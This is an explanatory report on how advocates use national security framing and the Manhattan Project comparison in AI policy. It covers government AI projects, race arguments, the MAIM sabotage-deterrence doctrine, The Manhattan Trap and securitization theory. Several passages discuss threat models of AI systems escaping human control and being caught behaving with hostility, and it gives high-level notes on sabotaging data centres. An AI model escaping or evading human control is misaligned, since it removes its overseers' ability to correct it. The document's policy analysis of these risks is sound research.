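# National Security Arguments and the Manhattan Project Comparison in AI Safety Advocacy

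## The Manhattan Project, the national security frame and policy support

Campaigners who want governments to act on the risks of advanced AI often present it as a national security issue, and many compare it with the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Companies and officials who want governments to avoid regulating AI use much of the same language. Whether this language wins support, and for which policies, is an empirical question.

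### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project ran from 1942 to 1946 and began out of fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938. In August 1939 Albert Einstein, with help from the émigré physicist Leo Szilard, wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt that uranium might make "extremely powerful bombs" possible and that German physicists were already studying it. Fehner and Gosling (2012), in *The Manhattan Project*, a history for the US Department of Energy, say Roosevelt responded cautiously at first, with limited federal money for research. The United States committed to a full-scale programme only in 1942, after the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor had brought it into the war. The German effort had already foundered by the middle of that year, but according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the Americans did not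 learn this until late in the war. People still disagree about what to conclude from the episode.

Roosevelt's government gave the job of building an atomic bomb to the Army Corps of Engineers, under Brigadier General Leslie Groves. Nobody knew which method would work, so Groves paid for two at once, with uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington. A laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the weapons. At its peak the project employed 130,000 people. It tested a plutonium bomb in July 1945, and in August the United States dropped one bomb each on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. A year later Congress moved the project from the Army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission.

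The Congressional Research Service published *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* in 2009, when some policymakers wanted an energy programme on the same model. It reports that the Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion, or about $22 billion in 2008 dollars, against an early estimate of roughly $148 million. In its most expensive year, the project took 1% of federal spending and 0.4% of gross domestic product (GDP). A proposal for a programme "on the scale of the Manhattan Project" could therefore mean very different sums, depending on the measure. Adjusted for inflation, the project's total cost over five years is a few tens of billions of today's dollars, while 0.4% of a US economy of around $30 trillion is about $120 billion in a single year.

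Secrecy extended to Congress, which funded the Manhattan Project. According to Groves, the Secretary of War discouraged members from asking questions or visiting sites, and in February 1944 congressional leaders effectively gave the War Department a blank cheque while knowing almost nothing about the work. The Congressional Research Service adds that Roosevelt and Congress could count on public support for the war as a whole, even though the public had never heard of the bomb. The project therefore never had to win a public argument, but anyone who openly proposes an AI programme in peacetime does, so the way they frame the issue matters.

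### The national security frame and its two versions

A frame is a way of presenting an issue that emphasizes some of its features over others. The national security frame presents advanced AI mainly as a matter of a state's safety from rivals, attackers or catastrophe. Competing frames present it as a consumer product, a threat to jobs or a source of economic growth. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a "national security lens" is the most effective way to handle AI's challenges, and applies it to three threats: rival states, rogue actors such as terrorists, and AI systems that escape human control. Political scientists use "securitization" to mean the process by which an audience comes to accept an issue as a threat that justifies exceptional measures.

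Two versions of the frame matter most, and they support different policies. The race frame holds that the country must build advanced AI before a rival does, and in American debate the rival is nearly always China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes OpenAI warning the US government of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", and describes how officials and companies use such warnings to argue against safety rules. On this view, safety rules slow development, and the delay itself endangers the nation.

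Abiri identifies three premises behind the argument that an AI race justifies dropping safety rules, which people who make the argument usually do not state in full. They are that a lead gained by going faster will last, that safety rules slow developers down by a meaningful amount, and that the extra speed adds more to national security than the missing safeguards take away. Abiri rejects all three, noting, for instance, that the measured performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine per cent to two in thirteen months. Someone who rejects only one of them can still believe in the race and want strict rules, so support for "beating China" and opposition to AI regulation should be measured separately.

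In the loss-of-control frame, the main concern is that AI's makers may be unable to control it, whichever country builds it. On its own, this is a claim about engineering, and people have often made it without mentioning armies or rivals. It becomes a national security argument once someone adds that a government's job is to protect its people from catastrophe, including one that begins in a foreign data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues make this argument, writing that a state that loses control of its AI while rushing for superiority endangers every other state as well.

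The two versions differ on whether AI development should speed up or slow down. Delay is dangerous if the worst outcome is that a rival gets there first, but haste is dangerous if the worst outcome is that somebody builds a system nobody can control. In the second case, winning the race may only determine which laboratory the disaster starts in. Many speeches contain both ideas. Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States to compete hard in chips and military AI, while rival powers use threats of sabotage to deter one another from any bid for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. A poll finding that most people regard AI as a national security issue therefore doesn't show what they want done about it.

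### Three requests in one comparison

The Manhattan Project comparison is just as ambiguous. "A Manhattan Project for" something is an old phrase in American politics, and listeners mostly take it to mean "a lot of money, quickly". Applied to AI, it can mean at least three different requests, which the following invented sentences illustrate.

- Build it first: "China is working on superintelligence, so Congress should fund a Manhattan Project that gets there before Beijing does."
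- Fund safety on that scale: "We do not know how to control the systems our companies are building, and we should spend on that problem what we once spent on the bomb."
- Do not repeat it: "The last time we raced to build a weapon because we feared a rival, we got an arms race, and we should not start another one with AI."

Published proposals use the Manhattan Project comparison to make three different requests. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" for racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) quotes the recommendation and asks how such a project could avoid making the country less safe. *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), a blog post from the Foundation for American Innovation,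 a US think tank, makes the plainest request for a project devoted to safety. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) rejects a "reckless" Manhattan Project toward AGI and proposes an Apollo programme for controllable and secure systems instead. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) goes further and argues that a race to superintelligence would defeat its own purpose.

Advocates use different parts of the history depending on what they want. Those who want to build first cite the German threat and the speed of the response. Those who want a safety programme cite the money, the concentration of talent and the government's control, and those who want restraint look mostly at what came after 1945. These positions overlap more than the invented sentences suggest. The Foundation for American Innovation post asks for a safety programme in which the government would train models far more powerful than companies could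 then afford, inside data centres cut off from the internet, to study how they fail. The post says it chose the Manhattan Project because the original tried to master the bomb and did nothing to slow its construction. A reader who favours a pause in AI development could agree with the post's entire diagnosis and still oppose its remedy.

Other countries also hear the comparison. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that a US national AI project would probably alarm other nations, that they could see it as a Manhattan Project, and that those running it might even call it one. Using the comparison to win funding in Washington could therefore speed up the competition that the US hoped to win.

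The comparison can still be useful for thinking about AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain and found that much of their value did not depend on a close likeness between the two technologies. The nuclear case supplied concepts, warnings about failed approaches, and a precedent that made radical proposals respectable enough to discuss. The last of these is closest to a claim about persuasion, but the review examined how scholars use the analogy, not whether it persuades voters or legislators.

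### Framing effects and policy support

A framing effect is a change in opinion caused by how a message presents the same issue. Suppose researchers ask 2,000 adults about a bill that would make companies test their most capable AI models before release. A random half first reads that the tests would stop China from exploiting flaws in American systems. The other half reads that the tests would protect consumers. If 64% of the first group and 58% of the second back the bill, the estimated framing effect is six percentage points. Random assignment should make the groups otherwise alike, and with a thousand people in each, chance alone would seldom produce a gap of more than about four points.

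Both groups have to read about the same bill. If one group read about a crash programme to beat China and the other about mandatory testing, the difference in support would mostly reflect how much people like each policy. Experiments on AI messages easily run into this problem because the race frame and the loss-of-control frame tend to come with different policy requests.

Amsalem and Zoizner (2020), in *Real, but Limited*, pooled 138 experiments on political framing and found that frames had medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions and negligible effects on behaviour. In the more realistic studies, where people met competing frames, the effects were small. This should temper expectations for AI, because anyone who hears that the country must win the AI race is also likely to hear eventually that nobody may be able to control the technology.

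Policy support here means willingness to back a named measure. It should be measured separately among the public, among lawmakers and in what governments adopt, because the three often differ. In *The Democratic Deficit in the States*, Lax and Phillips (2012) estimated public support for 39 policies in the American states. States were more likely to have a policy when it was more popular there, but policy matched what the majority wanted only half the time. A message that raises support by five points may therefore improve a bill's chances, though even majority support does not guarantee that it will pass.

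Part of the gap between public opinion and policy arises in the legislature. *When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents?* (Matsusaka, 2025) compared 4,192 votes by state legislators on 33 laws with each district's results in later referendums on the same laws. Legislators voted with their district's majority 66% of the time. The figure is probably higher for ordinary laws, since these were laws that citizens had fought to overturn. But when a legislator's ideology conflicted with the district's majority view, the legislator followed ideology in 72% of cases, and holding a competitive seat made no detectable difference. This suggests that advocates who persuade a lawmaker's voters may still have to persuade the lawmaker separately.

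Lawmakers can also misread the public. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared surveys of 4,852 foreign policy leaders, including members of Congress, officials and think-tank staff, with surveys of 13,687 American adults between 2004 and 2024. The leaders consistently thought the public was more isolationist than it was. If they misjudge public opinion on AI in the same way, the people who would have to negotiate or ratify a treaty with China, for example, could fail to notice growing public support for one.

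Other evidence suggests that elites may react to a message in much the same way as the public, even when their opinions differ. An earlier meta-analysis by Kertzer covered experiments run in parallel on political elites and ordinary citizens. Guntermann and Lenz, in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*, report that it found a significant difference in treatment effects between the two groups in only 19 of 162 comparisons. An experiment on ordinary adults therefore gives a reasonable first guess at how an argument would move a legislator's opinion, but it is a poor guide to how that legislator will vote.

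Each kind of evidence on the security argument has its own limitation. Theory can explain why talk of threats should favour exceptional measures, but not how strongly. Historical cases involve real stakes, but researchers cannot rerun them without the argument. Surveys measure how many people want something, and trade-off questions, which make people choose between two goods such as safety rules and a lead over China, also measure their priorities. Neither can show whether a message caused those preferences. Matsusaka adds that poll questions usually cover the concept of a law, while voters may care about its details. Experiments isolate the effect of a message, though usually on people who have just read it and have heard no reply. Fictional scenarios and mock-up campaigns, which are realistic but never launched, make an argument vivid, but they are evidence of persuasion only if someone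 measures an audience's reaction. Reports from lawmakers' offices come from close to the decision, but often through advocates with an interest in claiming success. Government action is the only direct evidence about adoption and the hardest to trace to any one argument, since a law that mentions China in its preamble may have passed because of lobbying, party discipline or a deal over something else.

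## What advocates have asked for in the name of national security

Between 2023 and 2026, American advocates cited national security in asking for a government safety laboratory, a crash programme to build superintelligence, mutual threats against any country that tries to build it, and a treaty banning its development. Despite these different requests, most of them expect superintelligence to bring overwhelming military power, and several think China could steal it from American companies. They differ mainly over what China would do if the United States held back.

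### A government safety laboratory

In a May 2023 Politico article, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation called for a Manhattan Project for AI safety, which he then described in more detail on the think tank's blog. He argued that powerful AI systems are more dangerous than nuclear weapons unless somebody can show how to control them, and that they were coming too fast for the usual government procedures. Over two years, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had moved their forecast for a weak form of AGI from around 2040 to 2026. Hammond wanted to protect civilization from a system that escapes control, and he was writing for policymakers in Washington. The blog post never mentions China.

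He gave the project five functions:

1. Bring together the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to disclose their plans in confidence and agree on safety protocols, which might also calm the race between them.
2. Build government-owned data centres with an "air gap", meaning no connection to outside networks, so that a powerful system could not escape onto the internet.
3. Make the companies work together on safety research, and make them train and test risky models inside secure facilities.
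4. Let academics and other outsiders study the inner workings of large models.
5. Supply computing power for the government's own models, to keep sensitive data private and to offset the power of the companies.

Participation would be compulsory, and officials from the Department of Energy or another civilian agency would be in charge. Hammond also proposed three tiers of risk, modelled on the safety levels of biological laboratories. Companies could do low-risk work freely, which covered nearly every commercial product of the time. For models somewhat more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, they would have to disclose their plans, accept safety tests and outside audits, and keep the model's weights private. (The weights are the learned numbers that make a model work, so anyone who copies them has the model.) The largest training runs could take place only in the government's data centres.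 Hammond presents the plan as an alternative to regulation and argues that licensing does nothing to stop bad actors, but for companies in the upper two tiers, his rules would have been hard to distinguish from licensing.

Hammond put the cost of the Manhattan Project at $24 billion in present-day dollars and the cost of training GPT-4 at no more than $200 million, so the same money would have paid for 120 such training runs. The Congressional Research Service's estimate implies that the Manhattan Project cost nearer $30 billion. Hammond called the $24 billion pocket change for the US government, a sixth of what it had lost to unemployment insurance fraud during the Covid pandemic. He thought several billion dollars would be enough to show what such models could do years before anyone could sell them.

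Such a project could cause the disaster it was meant to study. Hammond conceded that it might leap straight to superintelligence, but he said he would rather find out under controlled conditions, where researchers might catch a hostile system in the act. He added that a bad result would give the government solid grounds for shutting down AI development. He thought a pause was unrealistic at the time because AGI would arrive anyway without a worldwide crackdown on research. His answer depends on the air gap containing a system more capable than any that people have had to contain, and on officials being willing to stop once they had the evidence.

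### A government project to win the race

The best-known case for a government project to build superintelligence is the 165-page *Situational Awareness*, which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published online in June 2024. According to Fortune (2025), he aimed it at American elites as a kind of "Long Telegram", the 1946 cable from Moscow that shaped US Cold War policy. He has since started a hedge fund, which Fortune put at $1.5 billion in October 2025, so he has a financial interest in how investors see AI.

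In *The Free World Must Prevail*, one chapter of the series, Aschenbrenner warns that China could reach superintelligence first. He imagines billions of automated scientists compressing a century of military progress into less than a decade. He uses the 1991 Gulf War to show how much a technological lead can matter. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but an American-led coalition with technology some 20 to 30 years ahead destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, even against a nuclear power, because better sensors could find its submarines, and swarms of tiny drones could disable its missiles before launch.

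He argues that China could compete by building more power stations than the United States and stealing American algorithms. He wants the "free world" to survive, and fears that a dictator with a perfectly obedient robot army could never be overthrown. He also thinks the lead over China matters for safety, because developers might need to stop for six months at a critical moment to make sure they can control their systems. They could do so with a two-year lead, but would almost certainly press on if the lead were only two months. This makes the risk of losing control of AI a reason for speed, so someone who fears runaway AI can support the race. The argument assumes that the leader would spend the time on safety.

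*IV. The Project* sets out what the government should do with that lead. Aschenbrenner argues that private companies cannot withstand Chinese espionage and that no chief executive should command what amounts to a superweapon. He thinks regulation would be too slow, since the crucial year would be more like fighting a war than writing safety standards. He expects the leading labs to merge, more or less voluntarily, into a joint venture with the government and the big cloud companies. The relationship might resemble the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Close allies would pool their resources, as Britain and the United States did on the atomic bomb under the secret Quebec Agreement of 1943. Other countries would get a share of the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects, an offer modelled on the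 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Aschenbrenner presents a government AI project mainly as a prediction. He expects some form of it by 2027 or 2028, whether or not people want it, and argues that if it is inevitable, starting early is better than starting late. He cites the slow start of the Manhattan Project, when the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 and officials ignored a British report that a bomb was feasible. He is less sure that the government would run the project well, and says only that the alternative is worse.

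Aschenbrenner's technical forecasts have so far held up better than his political ones. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach checked the essay against the record on 21 May 2026 and found that most of its technical calls had come true or were on course. But two years after the widely read essay appeared, its central policy request had not been met. The labs had not merged, Congress had not approved trillions of dollars in spending, no coalition of democracies had formed, and the United States had loosened its export controls. These results are provisional, since some of the deadlines run to 2028 or later.

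The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) is a think tank founded by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. Its *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump's Transition Team* asked for "moonshot" programmes modelled on the Manhattan Project to win what it called the AGI competition with China. Within months, Schmidt also co-authored *Superintelligence Strategy*, which warns against a bid for superintelligence. The two positions can be reconciled, since a country could invest heavily in AI without seeking a monopoly, but the memo's readers would have to know at what point investment becomes a bid for one.

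### Securing the labs before racing

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) focuses first on theft, whereas many supporters of a government project think first about how fast the United States can build. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who run Gladstone AI, a company that works on AI and national security, spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers, intelligence professionals and former special forces operators. They concluded that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab. They also argue, in some tension with the usual race framing, that until the labs are secure "there is no lead for us to lose", because whatever American researchers discover may reach the Chinese military before it reaches their own.

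"America's Superintelligence Project" treats sabotage as seriously as theft. In November 2024 its authors toured an AI data centre with former special forces operators, who described an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 that could put a $2 billion facility out of action for at least six months. Some weaknesses lie in the supply chain. A single Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes 70% of the world's baseboard management controllers, small chips that monitor a server even when it is switched off, and an attacker who controlled them could use them to get into the server. The published version leaves out many details for security reasons, and much of the rest comes from unnamed sources, so readers can follow the reasoning but have little means of checking how bad the problem is.

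Harris and Harris want the United States to keep a lasting advantage over China, with enough oversight to stop any person or small group from seizing control of the technology. They write for the US government and give the proposed project three tasks:

- Delay China's progress actively, with some of the strongest tools that national security agencies have.
- Secure American research against theft.
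- Advance towards a superintelligence that people can control, but only after the research is secure.

The Department of Energy would probably oversee the project, and companies would do most of the work, because even officials said the government would manage it badly day to day.

Within two years, AI spending had grown well beyond the scale that the Manhattan Project comparison suggested. Harris and Harris report that the largest cloud companies expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, most of it for AI. Hammond's $24 billion would have covered about a month of that. Harris and Harris therefore propose that private investors keep paying for more capable models in return for a share of the profits, and that the government pay for the security, control and oversight that investors have no reason to fund. Congress could in principle pay for everything, but they doubt it would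 do so before AI had shown abilities close to those of a weapon of mass destruction, and by then it would be too late to start securely.

Slowing a nuclear-armed rival by covert means could start a war. Harris and Harris accept that it risks escalation, but reply that the present course does too, since any company that claims to be nearing a superweapon will provoke other states. They also admit that superintelligence may be impossible to control, and want better intelligence on China partly so that the United States could choose not to build it. However, they dismiss cooperation. They say no national security professional they spoke to took it seriously, and cite Russia's violations of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty and China's refusal to discuss its nuclear build-up. The interviews are useful evidence of opinion among the people they spoke to, an important audience for any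 security argument, but weaker evidence of what China would agree to. Harris and Harris still suggest that the project could develop ways to verify a treaty without trusting the other side, such as tamper-proof monitoring built into AI chips, though they think these are years away.

### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang accept much of this picture in *Superintelligence Strategy* and argue that it should keep states from making a bid for superintelligence at all. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The argument runs as follows:

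1. A state that nears superintelligence endangers its rivals whatever happens next. If it keeps control of the system it can dominate them, and if it loses control the system may threaten everyone.
2. A rival that sees this coming will not wait for the project to succeed.
3. It can interfere in many ways, from covert operations that spoil training runs to physical attacks on data centres and power supplies.
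4. Each side knows that the other can do this, so a grab for sole control would bring a crippling response, and neither side should try.

Hendrycks and colleagues want to protect the survival of states, and they write for the governments that would issue or receive the threats. They mostly ask for ways to keep the stand-off stable. They want rivals to make clear in advance which steps would provoke which response, build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, and allow some view into one another's facilities. The result is a restraint on the most ambitious projects that requires little trust and does not limit ordinary competition in AI.

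Unlike mutual assured destruction, which threatens retaliation after an attack, MAIM threatens to stop a rival's AI project before it is finished. This difference matters a great deal because a missile launch is hard to mistake, whereas under MAIM a state has to judge when its rival is getting too close. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours an international halt to frontier AI development, says there has to be a level of progress that outsiders can detect and at which an attack would still come in time to prevent smarter-than-human AI. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would struggle to see each other's progress reliably. A large data centre shows up on satellite images, but a better algorithm doesn't. A state that misread the signs could attack a harmless project or miss a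 dangerous one.

Other critics doubt that the threat would deter anyone. A RAND researcher argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that it "just isn't credible", because neither country could strike the other's AI effort hard enough without nuclear weapons. Wildeford is similarly sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. The attack that Gladstone's operators described, which would cost very little and do half a year's damage, suggests that individual facilities are more fragile than this objection implies. But a country with dozens of large data centres could lose one and carry on, so this fragility does not settle whether anyone could stop a national programme.

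Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would tolerate a rival turning its lead in AI into permanent dominance. They argue that capable states would probably threaten sabotage even if no one had proposed a doctrine, and that stabilizing measures could turn those threats into deterrence. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, likewise treats the use of force against rival projects as a prediction central to the argument. The reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks states could simply choose not to threaten rival projects. It is less reassuring if the critics are right about detection, because states might then sabotage each other often, and risk war, without deterring each other.

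### The argument that racing defeats itself

*The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that if the two assumptions behind the case for racing to superintelligence are true, a race is more dangerous to the racing state than mutual restraint. The first assumption is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The second is that states are well-informed, rational actors that put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman do not need to show that these assumptions are true, because anyone who rejects them has no reason to race.

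The first danger is war. If superintelligence could disable a rival's nuclear forces, a nuclear-armed rival would have good reason to attack the project before it finished. The United States could avoid this only if its rivals didn't see what was at stake, if it could hide the project, or if its rivals thought they might win. If rivals didn't see the stakes, there would be no race. Hiding the project is implausible because it would need enormous data centres, and Harris and Harris report that everyone they asked agreed that China would know. If rivals thought they might win, the race would be close, with no margin for safety. Leaks would help a rival catch up, but preventing them would give it a stronger motive to attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would also make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to end in war.

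Even a state that avoided war would have to keep control of what it built. Katzke and Futerman argue that loss of control is both more likely and worse if AI gives a decisive advantage, though they take no position on how likely it is in general. A system that can defeat every army on Earth is by definition catastrophic if nobody controls it. A first developer would gain such an advantage only if AI improved extremely quickly, since with gradual progress other states would catch up or step in. Such quick improvement would also leave the least time for safety methods to keep up.

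If the system does what its operators want, then those operators, perhaps one company or one part of the security services, would have the same overwhelming power over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. This would make a coup far easier. *The Manhattan Trap* cites this risk to dispute the claim that America must race to save democracy, arguing that a fast, secret project would make it hard to build in democratic checks. Aschenbrenner worries about the same concentration of power, but thinks that the constitution, the courts and officers who refuse illegal orders offer better protection than a company's board does. Even if he is right, both options may be dangerous.

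Supporters of a race often call it unfortunate but unavoidable. That describes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and both end up worse off than if they had held back. Katzke and Futerman think the situation is closer to a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, each state scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. If the other side holds back with probability *p*, holding back scores 10*p* on average and racing scores 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is therefore better whenever *p* is above one ninth, about 11%. An inspection system could be far from perfect and still provide that much confidence.

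The strongest counterargument is in *The Free World Must Prevail*, which calls a safety treaty fanciful because "breakout" would be too easy. If a lead of months could bring permanent dominance, each side would be tempted to cheat and would fear that the other was already cheating. Aschenbrenner is in effect disputing the game's score of 2 for a state that races alone. If that score were 9, holding back would make sense only if the other side were more likely than not to do the same. If it were above 10, the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma, and racing would be the better choice even if a state were certain that the other would hold back. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether a state that won the race alone would be safe afterwards. Katzke and Futerman's three dangers are reasons to think it would not, and if they are right, the score should stay low.

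Katzke and Futerman also address the risk of cheating. Arms control tends to work when inspectors can tell the military version of a technology from the civilian one, and when the technology is not yet used throughout the economy, so that inspections reveal few other secrets. AI in general meets neither condition. They argue that a project to build superintelligence might meet both, because it would need the world's largest data centres and nobody's economy would depend on it yet. This is perhaps the weakest part of the paper. The companies most likely to build superintelligence run their commercial services on much the same chips, and Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that control would become harder if developers learned to spread training across many sites or to do it with far less computing power.

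A realistic government might also doubt the other side however good the inspections were. *The Manhattan Trap* gives an example in which American leaders see a 10% risk of losing control of their own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't. If they think a Chinese superintelligence would be as disastrous as losing control of their own, they will build. An agreement that reduced the chance of China building one to below 10% would reverse the decision, even if the leaders remained just as selfish. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) similarly uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Both papers appeal to national survival and ask leaders for a treaty, which makes them the clearest examples of national security arguments for restraint.

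### Campaigns aimed at the public

All these texts address officials and other specialists, but in 2026 the framing of AI as a race with China also reached the public through social media. WIRED reported that Build American AI, a nonprofit, was paying influencers to promote American AI and present Chinese AI as a threat. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* summarizes WIRED's reporting that the campaign encouraged influencers to discuss how China's progress could put American jobs, data privacy and national security at risk. Jobs and data privacy are more personal concerns than any in Aschenbrenner or Gladstone, and would matter to viewers who never think about military power.

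Build American AI has ties to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). The super PAC's backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Leading the Future wants a single national framework for AI and opposes a patchwork of state laws. Build American AI had about $50 million in cash by the end of August 2026, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026). It planned to spend millions defending data centres before the midterm elections, beginning in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. As a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, it generally does not have to name its donors publicly under US law.

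The influencers could make viewers fear Chinese AI without advancing their backers' policy aims, because those viewers may still want states to regulate American AI. The size of the budget is evidence only of what the backers expect to work.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on the most powerful AI, chose other themes for its own advertisements in 2026. Their slogan, "Protect what's human", appeals to concern for people in general, while the security texts appeal to concern for the nation or the free world. The institute is not averse to security arguments, since Anthony Aguirre, one of its founders, co-wrote the Roussel paper, which appeals to national self-interest. An organization can reasonably speak to governments about survival and to the public about human life, but it would learn little about how well one message works from the success of the other.

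### Texts and requests

| Text or campaign | Threat | To be protected | Request | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation for American Innovation (Hammond) | AI that nobody can control | Civilization | Government safety project with secure data centres | Washington policymakers |
| Situational Awareness (Aschenbrenner) | China reaching superintelligence first | The "free world" | Government-led project with allies | American elites |
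| SCSP | China winning the AGI competition | US leadership | "Moonshot" AGI programmes | Trump transition team |
| Harris and Harris | Chinese theft and sabotage, then loss of control | Lasting US advantage under democratic oversight | Secure the labs, delay China, then build | US government |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A rival's bid for superintelligence | Survival of states | Stable deterrence through threats of sabotage | Governments of major powers |
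| *The Manhattan Trap* | The race itself | National survival and liberal democracy | Verified treaty against building superintelligence | US policymakers |
| Build American AI | Chinese AI | American jobs, data and security | Support for American AI | Social media users |

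## What theories of security politics predict

Advocates who call AI a national security matter hope that governments will respond with urgency, money and authority. The leading theory of security politics gives reasons to expect that response, but also to doubt that advocates could control what governments did next.

### How an issue becomes a security issue

The theory comes from a group of scholars called the Copenhagen School. In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), Ole Wæver treats "security" as a speech act, meaning that saying the word is itself an action, like making a promise or naming a ship. By calling a development a security problem, a president claims a special right to use whatever means are needed to block it.

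Wæver keeps the term for threats to a state's independence, especially sudden ones. These take priority because a state that loses its independence can no longer decide anything else. He compares this to Carl von Clausewitz's account of war, in which politicians choose to enter a war, but each side then makes victory its goal and commits all its forces. Wæver thinks states can follow the same pattern of challenge, resistance and escalation without any fighting. A technology race with China is an obvious possible example.

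At that stage Wæver held that something is a security problem when elites declare it to be one. The 1998 book he wrote with Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde gives the audience a larger role. As Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains, a speaker presents something as an urgent threat to the survival of a "referent object", the thing that needs protection. If the relevant audience accepts the claim, emergency measures become legitimate and the issue moves "beyond the established rules of the game".

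An invented example shows how this could work for AI:

1. The US national security adviser briefs the leaders of Congress. Her office gives her words a weight that a blogger's would not have.
2. She tells them that a Chinese laboratory is a year away from superintelligence, after which the United States could no longer defend itself. The threat is China, and the referent object is American independence.
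3. The congressional leaders are the audience, because they control the money and the laws. The public does not have to hear about any of it.
4. They accept the claim, approve a secret budget, exempt the project's power stations from environmental review and suspend the safety tests that a recent law requires.

If the leaders had held open hearings and voted for an ordinary research budget, the adviser's attempt to securitize AI would have failed, even though she got some money. If she had instead warned of a system that neither Washington nor Beijing could control, the referent object would have been humanity, and the exceptional measures might have included an international halt, with Chinese inspectors inside American data centres. Securitization theory is about how the choice of threat and referent object affects what listeners will authorize, and it can't be used to judge whether either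 warning is true.

McDonald, in *Securitization and the Construction of Security*, objects that securitization theory is too narrow because it concentrates on dominant speakers, single moments and the naming of threats. The objection is fair in the case of AI, where the race frame spread through years of company submissions, think-tank papers and speeches. A researcher who looked only for one decisive declaration might miss most of that process.

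### Why great powers fail to act together

Wæver doubted that security language could work for anything larger than a state. "The concept of security refers to the state," he wrote in 1995, and he saw no comparable tradition behind the security of individuals or of the world. He and Buzan returned to the problem in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009). States easily cast one another as threats, but someone who speaks for the whole world has trouble finding an audience. They used "macrosecuritization" for appeals to protect something larger than a state, such as Western civilization or humanity.

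Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations, wrote his dissertation on why appeals to protect humanity (macrosecuritization) so often fail. According to the abstract, reproduced in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, no world authority can speak or act for humanity, so the outcome depends on whether the great powers agree. Their leaders hear two competing accounts of the danger. In one, a technology threatens everyone and states must restrain themselves together. In the other, the danger is a rival who has the technology, and the nation must be stronger. Sears argued that which account wins depends on how stable the balance of power is, which domestic groups influence the government, and what leaders believe about the threat. Appeals to protect humanity fail when fear of the rival outweighs fear of the technology.

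Sears studied three cases closely and several others more briefly. The three were the attempt to put atomic energy under international control between 1942 and 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention between 1968 and 1972, and AI since 2014. Belfield (2023), in *Nathan Sears*, divides the cases by result. The great powers agreed to extraordinary action on nuclear proliferation, biological weapons and nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from burning cities would chill the planet. They did not agree to it on climate change, AI, the loss of biodiversity, international control of atomic energy or a ban on nuclear weapons.

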